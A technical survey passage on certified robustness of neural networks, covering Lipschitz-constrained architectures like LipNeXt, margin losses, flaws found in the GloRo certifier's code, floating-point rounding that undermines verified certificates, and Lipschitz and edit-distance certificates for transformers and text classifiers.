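ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it sets negative inputs to zero, which shortens the vector. The three-neuron network shows the effect. Its third neuron only made the score steeper beyond x = 2, so removing it changes no answers and leaves 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The weights into the two remaining neurons and the weights out of them each have norm √2, so the product bound is 2, although the true constant is now 1. Dividing both sets of weights by √2 makes each layer 1-Lipschitz but halves the slope. With the boundary still at −1 and 1, the score and the certified radius at x = 0.2 are both 0.4.

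One neuron with an absolute value can replace the two ReLUs:

f(x) = 1 − |x|.

Both weights now have size 1, so the product bound is exactly 1, and the certified radius at x = 0.2 is 0.8, the full distance to the boundary. The score equals the distance to the boundary throughout the positive class and minus that distance in the negative class. At x = 3, for example, the score is −2 and the boundary is 2 away.

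A score with this property is a signed distance function. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) points out that its certificates are exact and that a single gradient step finds the nearest adversarial example. Such a function exists for practically any decision boundary, but nobody can write down the one for the best possible classifier, because that classifier's boundary is unknown.

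Larger 1-Lipschitz networks often use MinMax, an activation that sorts neuron values in pairs. Sorting preserves the length of the vector because it only reorders the values. Brau and colleagues describe a proof that networks with a more general sorting activation can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, although the proof measures distance in L-infinity. A 2025 proof gives a similar result for ReLU networks built from residual blocks.

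### Losses that enlarge the margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have margins close to zero, which make its certificates correct but useless. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, falls as the probability of the true class rises, so an ordinary network can keep lowering it by scaling up its scores. In an MNIST experiment by Béthune and colleagues, the norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while accuracy stayed at around 99 percent. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot keep scaling up its scores, so its loss has to be designed to produce margins of a suitable size.

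An image is certified at L2 radius ε when its margin exceeds √2 ε. The hinge loss penalises any shortfall:

max(0, √2 ε − (score of the true class − best other score)).

A smoother alternative subtracts √2 ε from the true class's score before applying cross-entropy, so the loss is low only if the true class still has the highest score after the subtraction. The GloRo loss gives the network an extra class meaning "not certified", whose score is the runner-up's plus √2 ε. LipNeXt uses a later loss, EMMA, which adjusts the amount subtracted for each image so that the true class needs a large margin mainly over its closest rival. Hu and colleagues train for radii of up to 1.5 times the one they intend to certify.

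### How LipNeXt works

Hu and colleagues usually approximate the matrix exponential with the first few terms of its power series, because computing it exactly at every step would be slow. A few terms are enough when the matrix A in the exponent is small, which it usually is because large networks need small learning rates, around 0.001. If the norm of A is below 0.05, they use I + A + A²/2. For larger norms they add terms, and when the norm is 1 or more they compute the full exponential.

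The shortened formula gives a matrix that is not exactly orthogonal, and for a rotation by 0.03 radians it lengthens vectors by about one part in ten million. Such errors accumulate, so after each pass through the data the algorithm replaces every W with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Every few steps, it also undoes half of the recent rotation to stabilize training. Leaving out either procedure lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point. LipNeXt also trains in 16-bit arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues warn that rounding error then limits how reliable the constant is.

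In place of convolutions, LipNeXt moves some of its channels by one pixel. (A channel is one feature recorded at every position of the image.) A layer rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix R, shifts a sixteenth of them in each of the four directions, and rotates them back:

Rᵀ S(R x),

where S is the shift. A second orthogonal matrix and the activation follow. Pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, so S merely rearranges the entries and preserves length.

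Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Two images with a single non-zero pixel each, in different places, are perpendicular, so a convolution that preserves distances must turn them into perpendicular shifted copies of its kernel. If the kernel had two or more non-zero entries, one could place the pixels so that the copies overlapped in exactly one non-zero entry, and they would not be perpendicular. This argument only works if the image is large enough that the copies don't also overlap by wrapping around the edges. The published theorem omits that condition and so has exceptions, such as the kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), which preserves all distances on a ring of three pixels. The exceptions do not affect LipNeXt's certificates, which only require that shifts preserve distances.

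Without the shifts, the network cannot combine information from different positions, and its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0 to 62.2 percent. Shifting every channel also lowered accuracy, to 79.0 percent. Hu and colleagues suspect that the network then loses information about where features were. They also add a learned number to each position to mark its location. These numbers cancel when one compares two images, so they do not change the Lipschitz constant.

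The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. With β = 0.5 it can do everything MinMax can, because rotating two values a and b into (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2, taking the absolute value of the first and rotating back gives the larger and the smaller of a and b. The default of β = 0.75 gave 85.0 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.4 percent for MinMax.

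At the end, the network reduces each channel to one number. Averaging over n positions would shrink changes by a factor of at least √n. LipNeXt instead takes the channel's L2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values), which has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for two radii. The table lists clean accuracy (the percentage of unaltered images classified correctly) and certified accuracy. Some of the earlier networks were also trained on pictures from an image generator.

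| Network | Parameters | Generated pictures | Clean, for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

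LipNeXt's lead over BRONet is large at radius 1. At 36/255, it leads by 3.6 percentage points over BRONet trained without generated pictures but only half a point over BRONet trained with them, although LipNeXt has more than twenty times as many parameters. A radius of 36/255 is also very small, allowing an attacker to change one entry by 36 brightness steps, or every entry of a 224-by-224 colour image by less than a tenth of a step.

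Randomized smoothing still certifies far more images at radius 1, up to 54.3 percent with a diffusion model, but it needs thousands of runs per image.

To test the effect of size, Hu and colleagues trained networks on 400 ImageNet classes and measured certified accuracy at radius 1. With 32 layers, it rose from 22.9 percent at 1,024 channels to 30.0 percent at 4,096, a gain of 1.6 to 2.0 points for each doubling of the parameters. Adding layers helped less. With 2,048 channels, certified accuracy rose from 22.4 percent with 8 layers to 26.9 percent with 64, and was 26.8 percent with 128. The paper describes the gains as non-saturating, which is true of width but not of depth.

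Training a larger network did not take proportionally longer. On the same eight graphics processors, the billion-parameter LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while BRONet took 10.5. Part of this speed comes from low-precision arithmetic, which BRONet cannot fully use because it relies on complex numbers, and which sometimes caused overflows in LiResNet.

The CIFAR-10 results, again in percent, cover more of the earlier designs.

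| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, generated pictures | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
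| LipNeXt, generated pictures | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Among networks trained without generated pictures, AOL remains best at the largest radius, but its clean accuracy is much lower. The larger LipNeXt does worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting on a small data set, and adding generated pictures raised every accuracy figure.

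### Batch normalization

Ordinary image classifiers often contain batch normalization layers, which LipNeXt's blocks leave out. During training, such a layer subtracts each feature's mean over a batch of examples and divides by the feature's standard deviation over that batch. It then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned constant.

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that these layers can undo the effect of orthogonal weights. For every depth m, there are orthogonal weight matrices for which the network with normalization has a Lipschitz constant of at least

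C e^(cm),

where C and c are positive and do not depend on m. The input here is a whole batch, and the constant compares the outputs for two batches.

Normalization can magnify small differences between inputs. The paper's simplified version divides each feature by its L2 norm over the batch without subtracting the mean. Suppose a batch has two examples, with features (1, 1) and (0, 0.01). An orthogonal matrix can replace the two features with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The difference is zero for the first example and tiny for the second, and normalization turns these values into 0 and 1. If the 0.01 had been −0.01, the values would have been 0 and −1. Changing the input by 0.02 therefore changes the output by about 2, which is 100 times as much.

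The proof compares two nearly identical batches. One feature in the first batch is an exact linear combination of the others, while in the second batch this is only approximately true. Soleymani and colleagues choose weights that make the second batch's features less alike at each layer, until they are nearly perpendicular. The first batch's features remain linearly dependent at every layer, because orthogonal matrices and rescaling preserve linear dependence. The outputs are therefore at least a fixed distance apart, even though the inputs can be exponentially close. The result extends to normalization with mean subtraction and to ReLU networks. It concerns the worst case, and in the experiments the distance between randomly chosen pairs of nearby batches showed no such growth.

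The theorem does not cover a classifier in normal use. After training, batch normalization stops computing statistics from the batch and uses stored ones. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that the layer's Lipschitz constant is then at most the largest value, over all features, of

|γ| / √(stored variance + a small constant).

The layer now multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds another, so one can merge it into the neighbouring linear layer, as *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) notes. The bound can still grow exponentially with depth. Twenty normalization layers with a constant of 2 each would multiply it by about a million. But one can calculate this growth from the stored numbers, whereas the theorem's growth comes from statistics that change with the input.

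Leaving these layers out of the calculation is unsafe. *LOTOS* (2024) cites evidence that when training limits the norm of a convolution, the normalization layer after it compensates. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) therefore constrains γ as well.

Soleymani and colleagues also tested trained classifiers with batch normalization. Noise that changed individual pixels did more harm than equally large noise that kept to an image's existing row and column patterns. This result agrees with their explanation but doesn't test the theorem directly, because the theorem is about dependence between features across a batch and the experiment altered patterns within single images.

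### Does a small constant cost accuracy?

The limit on the Lipschitz constant does not by itself explain LipNeXt's low accuracy of 57 percent on unaltered ImageNet photographs. Béthune and colleagues argue that such a limit excludes no classifier, because dividing all the scores of a network with constant L by L produces a 1-Lipschitz function with the same classifications. For example, dividing the original three-neuron network by 4 makes it 1-Lipschitz, but its certified radius at x = 0.2 is still only 0.2, compared with 0.8 for 1 − |x|. The question is therefore whether a network can be accurate and also have large margins.

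Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that nothing in the standard image collections prevents it. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in L-infinity, almost seven times the usual attack size of 8/255. If two classes are at least 2r apart, the function

f(x) = (distance to the negative class − distance to the positive class) / 2r

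has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. At any positive example the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1 and the certified radius is at least r. The same holds for negative examples with the signs reversed.

This proves that an accurate and robust classifier exists for separated classes, but not that anyone can learn it from a sample. The formula depends on the distance to every possible member of a class. With only the training images, a new picture of a cat may be closer to some dog than to any cat, and the function will misclassify it. Yang and colleagues found that the robust training methods they tested did much better on training images than on new ones. They conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current methods, and they narrowed the gap between training and new images somewhat with dropout, which switches off random neurons during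 training.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, offer a reason why robust networks may have to be very large. Take n training examples with d inputs each and a network with p parameters. If the network fits the examples more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

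√(nd/p).

On many kinds of data with a high dimension d, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L has nearly the same value everywhere, so the probability that it matches n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so for one of them to match the labels, p has to be at least about nd/L². Fitting n examples with a constant of around 1 therefore takes about nd parameters, compared with about n when the constant doesn't matter.

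For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a good robust network needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, at least five times as many as the largest LipNeXt has. They call this estimate highly speculative. It replaces the number of pixels with a guess at how many dimensions matter, and it assumes 14 million images. The usual thousand-class training set has about 1.3 million, which would lower the estimate to roughly the size of LipNeXt. Their theorem concerns squared error on noisy training labels, so it doesn't directly limit accuracy on new images.

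In practice, training for larger certificates lowers accuracy. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt classifies 57.0 percent of unaltered images correctly when trained for radius 36/255 and 41.0 percent when trained for radius 1. The architecture and the limit on the Lipschitz constant are the same, so the difference comes from the margin required in training. Béthune and colleagues observed the same trade-off with small networks on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the scores by a factor before computing cross-entropy. A large factor favoured accuracy, which reached 88.2 percent, and a small one favoured robustness. They argue that leaving this factor at its default of 1 is partly why 1-Lipschitz networks have a reputation for low accuracy. They also proved that the classifier with the largest average certificate, counting certificates for wrong answers as negative, can be barely more accurate than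 guessing.

Researchers disagree about what limits these networks most. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) reports that they generally have more trouble fitting the training data than generalising from it, and proposes a more flexible activation. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that training for Lipschitz certificates need not harm accuracy if the network has enough capacity. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) instead emphasises the amount of data. Brau and colleagues cite its finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percent to certified accuracy. The LipNeXt results suggest that the main limit depends on the data set. On CIFAR-10, a larger network needed extra training images to improve at every radius, while on ImageNet, increasing width alone still helped at two billion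 parameters.

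## GloRo: a certifier that issued false certificates

A Lipschitz certificate depends on the program that computes the constant and compares it with the margin. If the computed constant is too small, the program certifies inputs that have adversarial examples nearby. The published code for GloRo (globally robust network) did this.

### How GloRo certifies

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, introduced the extra "not certified" class. If class j has the highest score y_j, the extra class's score for a radius ε is

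the largest value of yᵢ + ε Lᵢⱼ over all other classes i,

where Lᵢⱼ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores. If y_j is still the highest score, no rival can overtake class j within distance ε, and the network returns j with a certificate. Otherwise it abstains. At x = 0.2, where the global constant certifies a radius of 0.2, the three-neuron network would answer for any ε below 0.2 and abstain for larger ones.

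The extra class is never the correct label, so ordinary training penalises abstentions and pushes the constant down. GloRo uses the product bound, which was useless for AlexNet but worked well here. For a CIFAR-10 network, the bound was 15.8 and the true constant was at least 11.0. Because the bound is global, the program computes it only once. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set then took 0.4 seconds, compared with about ten hours for randomized smoothing.

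### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

The product bound needs the operator norm of each weight matrix M, which GloRo estimates by power iteration. It starts from a random vector v, then repeatedly replaces v with MᵀMv and rescales it to length 1. This turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is ‖Mv‖. M stretches no vector of length 1 by more than its operator norm, so the estimate is either exact or too low.

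The matrix M = diag(2, 1) doubles the first entry of a vector and leaves the second unchanged. If the score is the first output, 2x₁, and x₁ = 0.5, then the margin is 1 and the boundary is 0.5 away. Starting from (1, 1)/√2, the first estimate of the norm is √2.5 ≈ 1.58 instead of 2, so the claimed radius is 1/1.58 ≈ 0.632 instead of 0.5. The table compares this with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

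| Steps | Power iteration | Claimed radius | Gram iteration | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 0.632 | 2.236 | 0.447 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 0.511 | 2.031 | 0.492 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 0.5007 | 2.001 | 0.4998 |

Every radius from power iteration is too large. Starting from (0, 1) makes the error worse, because v never changes direction and the estimate stays at 1, which doubles the radius. Errors also accumulate over layers. If the estimates for ten layers are each 1 percent low, their product is almost 10 percent low.

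Leino and colleagues ran only a few steps of the method at a time during training, where an underestimate does little harm, and wrote that it must be run to convergence before certifying. Convergence makes the error small, but it doesn't make the estimate an upper bound.

### The 98.42 percent demonstration

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a more serious problem in how the code rescaled v. To avoid dividing by zero, it added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing. This matters when the weights are small. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, MᵀM is 10⁻¹⁰, so a vector of length 1 comes out with length

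10⁻¹⁰ / (10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁹) = 1/11,

and each further step shrinks it about tenfold. The code's estimate of the norm was 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, almost 6 percent too low. (Shrinking v would do no harm if the code finally divided ‖Mv‖ by the exact length of v. Four steps reproduce the published estimate if that division also adds 10⁻⁹, to the squared length.)

An attacker can make a layer's weights small without changing what the network computes. In the three-neuron network, the attacker can halve everything going into the neurons, including the threshold of 2, and double the weights out of them. Every score stays the same, and so does the true product bound of 5.74. If the attacker repeated this enough times, the rescaling error would make the computed constant fall towards zero. The claimed radius at x = 0.2 would then grow without limit, although the boundary is still 0.8 away.

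Tobler and colleagues took an MNIST network with ordinary training and an accuracy of 98.45 percent, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. GloRo's code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 percent at an L2 radius of 1.58. The network that Leino and colleagues had trained for this radius reached a certified accuracy of 62.8 percent. Attacks on the altered network found adversarial examples within the radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

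Anyone could publish such a network online, and users who checked it with GloRo's code would wrongly conclude that it was robust. An attacker who chooses only the initial weights can also exploit the error, even if the victim then runs GloRo's robust training.

### Ties and vanishing numbers

Tobler and colleagues found two other flaws. In one, the code was supposed to leave out only the winning class when it computed the extra class's score, but it left out every class tied with the winner. If all the scores were equal, no class remained, the extra score became minus infinity, and the code certified the input at any radius. Such an input is on the decision boundary, so its correct radius is zero. The researchers used gradient descent to find inputs like this for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks. A tie between only the top two classes would also produce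 a false certificate if the other scores were far enough below.

The other flaw appears when weights are extremely small, around 10⁻³⁸. Multiplying numbers of this size gives a result too small for 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds it to zero. GloRo's code computed a Lipschitz constant of zero for a toy network with such weights, so it certified every input at every radius.

All these flaws are in GloRo's code. The theorem behind it is correct.

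### The verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues wrote their replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. They proved that whenever the program certifies a list of scores at a given radius, no change within that radius alters the class of any input that produces those scores. The proof takes a few standard mathematical facts as axioms. The program calculates with exact fractions, so it does not round tiny numbers to zero.

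For the operator norms it uses Gram iteration, which starts from A₀ = M and repeatedly computes

Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ᵀ Aₖ₋₁.

Each step squares the operator norm, so ‖M‖ is the 2ᵏ-th root of ‖Aₖ‖. The program replaces ‖Aₖ‖ with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the operator norm. For diag(2, 1), whose operator norm is 2, the initial bound is √5 ≈ 2.236. After one step the matrix is diag(4, 1) and the bound is √(√17) ≈ 2.031. After two steps the matrix is diag(16, 1) and the bound is the fourth root of √257, about 2.001. The bound tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest stretching factor dominate the others. Stopping early only makes the certified radius smaller.

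The matrix entries would soon become enormous, so the program divides each matrix by an upper bound on its Frobenius norm and truncates the result to 16 decimal places. It measures the truncation error and adds an upper bound on it when it undoes the division. It also computes square roots with a method that starts above the true root and never falls below it.

The table gives results in percent for three networks that Tobler and colleagues trained with GloRo's method. The "Certified" column also includes wrong answers.

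| Data | Radius | Accuracy | Certified | Certified accuracy | Time to compute the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4 | 95.74 | 95.40 | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1 | 83.65 | 79.54 | about 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7 | 46.12 | 35.95 | 19 hours |

After that, each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds. GloRo's own code certified 0.02 to 0.30 percentage points more of the images on the same networks, so its constants were nearly right for models that had not been tampered with.

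The verified program covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that a layer adds), and only L2 distance. This restriction matters on CIFAR-10, where the best GloRo-style networks of other designs reach 78.1 percent certified accuracy at the same radius, though without a verified certifier.

### A verified certifier and an inexact network

The Dafny proof also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers. In practice, networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each operation. Murray (2026) showed in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that this rounding is enough to make some of the verified program's certificates false.

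On the three networks in the table, the false certificates Murray found had radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. A search at the normal radii found none. But someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so adding a million to 0.8 and subtracting it again gives 0.8125, and a score of 0.03 becomes zero.

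The altered network was still 98.33 percent accurate, and the verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10. The search could have missed some, so these are minimum counts.

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because rounding turns the score into a staircase, which has no finite constant. Murray instead keeps the constant L of the exact network and certifies an input only if, for every rival class,

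computed margin > Lε + E₁ + E₂.

Here L is the constant for the margin over that rival, E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at the input itself, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. The method computes both bounds by tracking the error through the network. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by slightly more than its operator norm, and adds new error proportional to the size of its input.

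The new check rejected all the known false certificates. The share of certified images fell only from 95.74 to 95.50 percent on the ordinary MNIST network, but from 46.12 to 18.90 percent on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images have much larger norms relative to the certified radius, so the rounding error is large compared with Lε. Network size does not explain the drop, since a network with the same hidden layers, trained on handwritten characters, lost only 1.2 points. Comparing the network with a 64-bit run of itself gives tighter error bounds, which raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95 percent. With 16-bit arithmetic, which LipNeXt uses in training, the check certified no images on any of Murray's networks.

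Murray also sped up Gram iteration by running it in 64-bit arithmetic and adding a bound on the rounding error, which cut the time for CIFAR-10 from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds. A proof assistant has checked the mathematics, but the program is unverified Python, so it could still contain programming errors like those in GloRo.

### Rounding errors in other certifiers

Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable to rounding errors because they certify right up to the decision boundary. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) built networks whose actual robustness differs from what such a verifier computes. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) adjusted the brightness of 32 test images until they lay almost exactly at the tested distance from the boundary. The complete verifier MIPVerify certified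 all 32 adjusted images. The incomplete verifier CROWN, whose bounds are looser, certified 29 of the originals but none of the adjusted ones. But loose bounds don't reliably prevent false certificates, because an attacker who can design the network can fool an incomplete verifier too.

Rounding can also make the certified radius itself too large. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, tested this on linear classifiers, for which the computed radius should be the exact distance to the boundary. Using random classifiers with up to 100 input dimensions, they moved each input towards the boundary by the computed radius and tried many nearby floating-point values. When they measured distance in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, they found adversarial examples within the radius in about half the cases. When they used a guaranteed upper bound on the distance instead,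 they found them in about 5 percent.

For neural networks, Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example and then ran a verifier on the image at exactly that distance. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (16 percent) for an ordinarily trained network. This rate applies to radii chosen to lie on the boundary and to distances measured with rounding, so it doesn't mean that 16 percent of certificates at normal radii are false.

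Subtracting a small constant from every radius is not safe, because the rounding error depends on the network and the input. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which the error reached about 1,000. They recommend rounded interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range and rounds the ends outwards. With two decimal places, 1/3 becomes the range from 0.33 to 0.34. The certifier then returns the lower end of the radius's range. On the random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

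Interval arithmetic of this kind accounts for rounding in the certifier's own calculation, but not in the network it certifies. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, which regularly wins the verification competition, and most of its rivals assume exact arithmetic in both the certifier and the network. PyRAT, another competitor, uses rounded intervals for its own calculations.

Rounding is a bigger problem when the owner of a network wants to prove that it is robust without revealing its weights. Zero-knowledge proofs make this possible, but they use arithmetic in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a large prime. Fractions must be approximated with a fixed number of digits, which loses more precision than floating point. Das, Ng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Azkaban* that earlier protocols overlooked this loss, so a false certificate could have a valid zero-knowledge proof. Their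 system performs interval analysis in a finite field, using versions of inner products, division and other operations designed to keep the bounds sound. It supports fully connected and convolutional networks, and they describe it as the first zero-knowledge system for certifying robustness. For a related fairness property, it produces proofs up to a hundred times as fast as the best earlier system.

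## Text classifiers and language models: certificates that count edits

The certificates described so far assume that an input is a list of numbers, each of which can change by an arbitrarily small amount. Text consists of separate characters or words, so the smallest change is one edit. A network turns text into numbers by giving each character or token (a word or piece of a word) a vector called an embedding. One can measure L2 distances between embeddings, but most points near an embedding don't correspond to any text. Inserting a word also shifts every later word, which can be a large change in L2 distance.

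A single edit can reverse the right answer, as when replacing one letter turns "now funny" into "not funny". Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) give the example of "I am happy" and "I am sad" in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*. A sentence-structure classifier should treat these two sentences alike, but a sentiment classifier should distinguish them, so no single distance between texts suits both tasks.

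### Attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Most language models are transformers, whose main component, attention, replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. In standard dot-product attention, the weight of token j in token i's average is proportional to e^(xᵢ·xⱼ), leaving out some learned matrices. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that this operation has no finite global Lipschitz constant.

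An example with three tokens, whose numbers are 0, 100 and −100, shows why. The first token gives all three the same weight, so its output is their average, 0. If its own number changes to 0.01, its products with the three numbers become roughly 0, 1 and −1, the weights become proportional to 1, 2.72 and 0.37, and the output rises to 57.5, a distance ratio of 5,750. With 1,000 in place of 100, a change of 0.001 moves the output by 575, a ratio of 575,000. In general, the slope at zero grows with the variance of the tokens' numbers, which has no upper limit.

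Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, in which the weight falls with the squared distance between two tokens. In the example, the tokens at 100 and −100 get almost no weight, and the output moves by only 0.01. The Lipschitz constant is finite if the same learned matrix is applied to both tokens in each comparison. For N tokens, their bound on the constant grows roughly as √N log N in the L2 norm. L2 attention doesn't help with existing models that use dot products.

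Dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) gives a bound that depends on the diameter of the set of allowed inputs, and suggests limiting that diameter to control the constant. According to Luo and colleagues, such bounds also grow with the length of the text. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the restriction to bounded inputs matters little in practice, since a real model has finitely many possible inputs. But a finite constant can still be far too large for a useful certificate.

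### Transformers trained with a Lipschitz bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the architecture and capped the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They removed the normalization layers and divided the dot products by the vectors' dimension d instead of the usual √d. They also changed the residual connections, because simply adding a block's output to its input can double the Lipschitz constant at every layer. In a network of N layers, each connection instead computes

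(N − 1)/N × input + 1/N × block(input),

which has a constant of at most 1 if the block does.

The table shows their results for models with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text. Accuracy is the percentage of next tokens predicted correctly.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer, an earlier design | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1 | 61 |
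| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2 | 14 |
| Weight norms up to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 | 160 |

The last model matched the ordinary transformer only after training on four times as much text. With its Lipschitz bound, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of around 10⁻²⁶³, which is smaller than any change of word. The activations suggest that the bound is extremely loose. A model with a bound below 2 reached 60 percent accuracy on the much smaller task of predicting Shakespeare's text.

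Newhouse and colleagues measure the distance between two inputs by the largest change at any token position, so changing one word can count as much as changing all of them. Even a tight Lipschitz bound based on this distance would not measure robustness by the number of edits. Lipschitz transformers also exist for images, including LipShiFT (2025), which *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites.

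### A Lipschitz constant per edit

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) bounds how much each edit can change a classifier's margin. Its method, LipsLev, covers convolutional networks that embed each character, apply convolutions and ReLU, sum the results over all positions and compute the scores from that sum.

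The hidden layers output sequences of vectors, so the method also needs a distance between those sequences. It uses the ERP distance, which pairs up the vectors of two sequences in order and may leave some unpaired. Each pair adds the distance between its two vectors to a total, and each unpaired vector adds its length. The ERP distance is the smallest total that any such pairing gives. Between (1, 5, 2) and (1, 3, 5, 2) it is 3, which comes from leaving the 3 unpaired. Comparing the sequences position by position would give 7.

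One edit changes the embedded text by at most M(E), which is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. For a convolution, each input vector contributes to as many outputs as the filter is wide, through a different matrix Kᵢ each time. The paper's bound is therefore the sum of the matrices' norms, M(K) = ‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖, for a filter of width q. ReLU and the final addition have bounds of 1. For predicted class y and rival r, whose output weights are w_y and w_r, the constant for a network with one convolution is

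G = ‖w_y − w_r‖ × M(K) × M(E),

and the certified radius is margin/G, rounded down to a whole number of edits. The smallest radius over all rivals applies. Computing it takes a single run of the network.

### A gap in the proof for insertions

The convolution bound is correct for replacements but can fail for insertions and deletions. One counterexample uses an alphabet of a and b with embeddings 1 and −1, and a filter of width 10 that subtracts the embedding of the last character in its window from that of the first. On the text "abab…" with 20 characters, the outputs after ReLU add up to 20. Inserting an a after the eleventh character shifts the later characters by one place and lowers the total to 12. M(E) and M(K) are both 2, so by the theorem one edit can change the total by at most 4, but this edit changes it by 8. The proof fails because it chooses the best pairing separately for each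 position in the filter, when all positions must use the same pairing.

For a network with one convolutional layer, multiplying the bound by the filter's width makes it valid again. The number of windows affected by an insertion or deletion is at most the filter's width, and each changes by at most M(K) × M(E). A more careful analysis might give a smaller factor.

### Certified accuracy by number of edits

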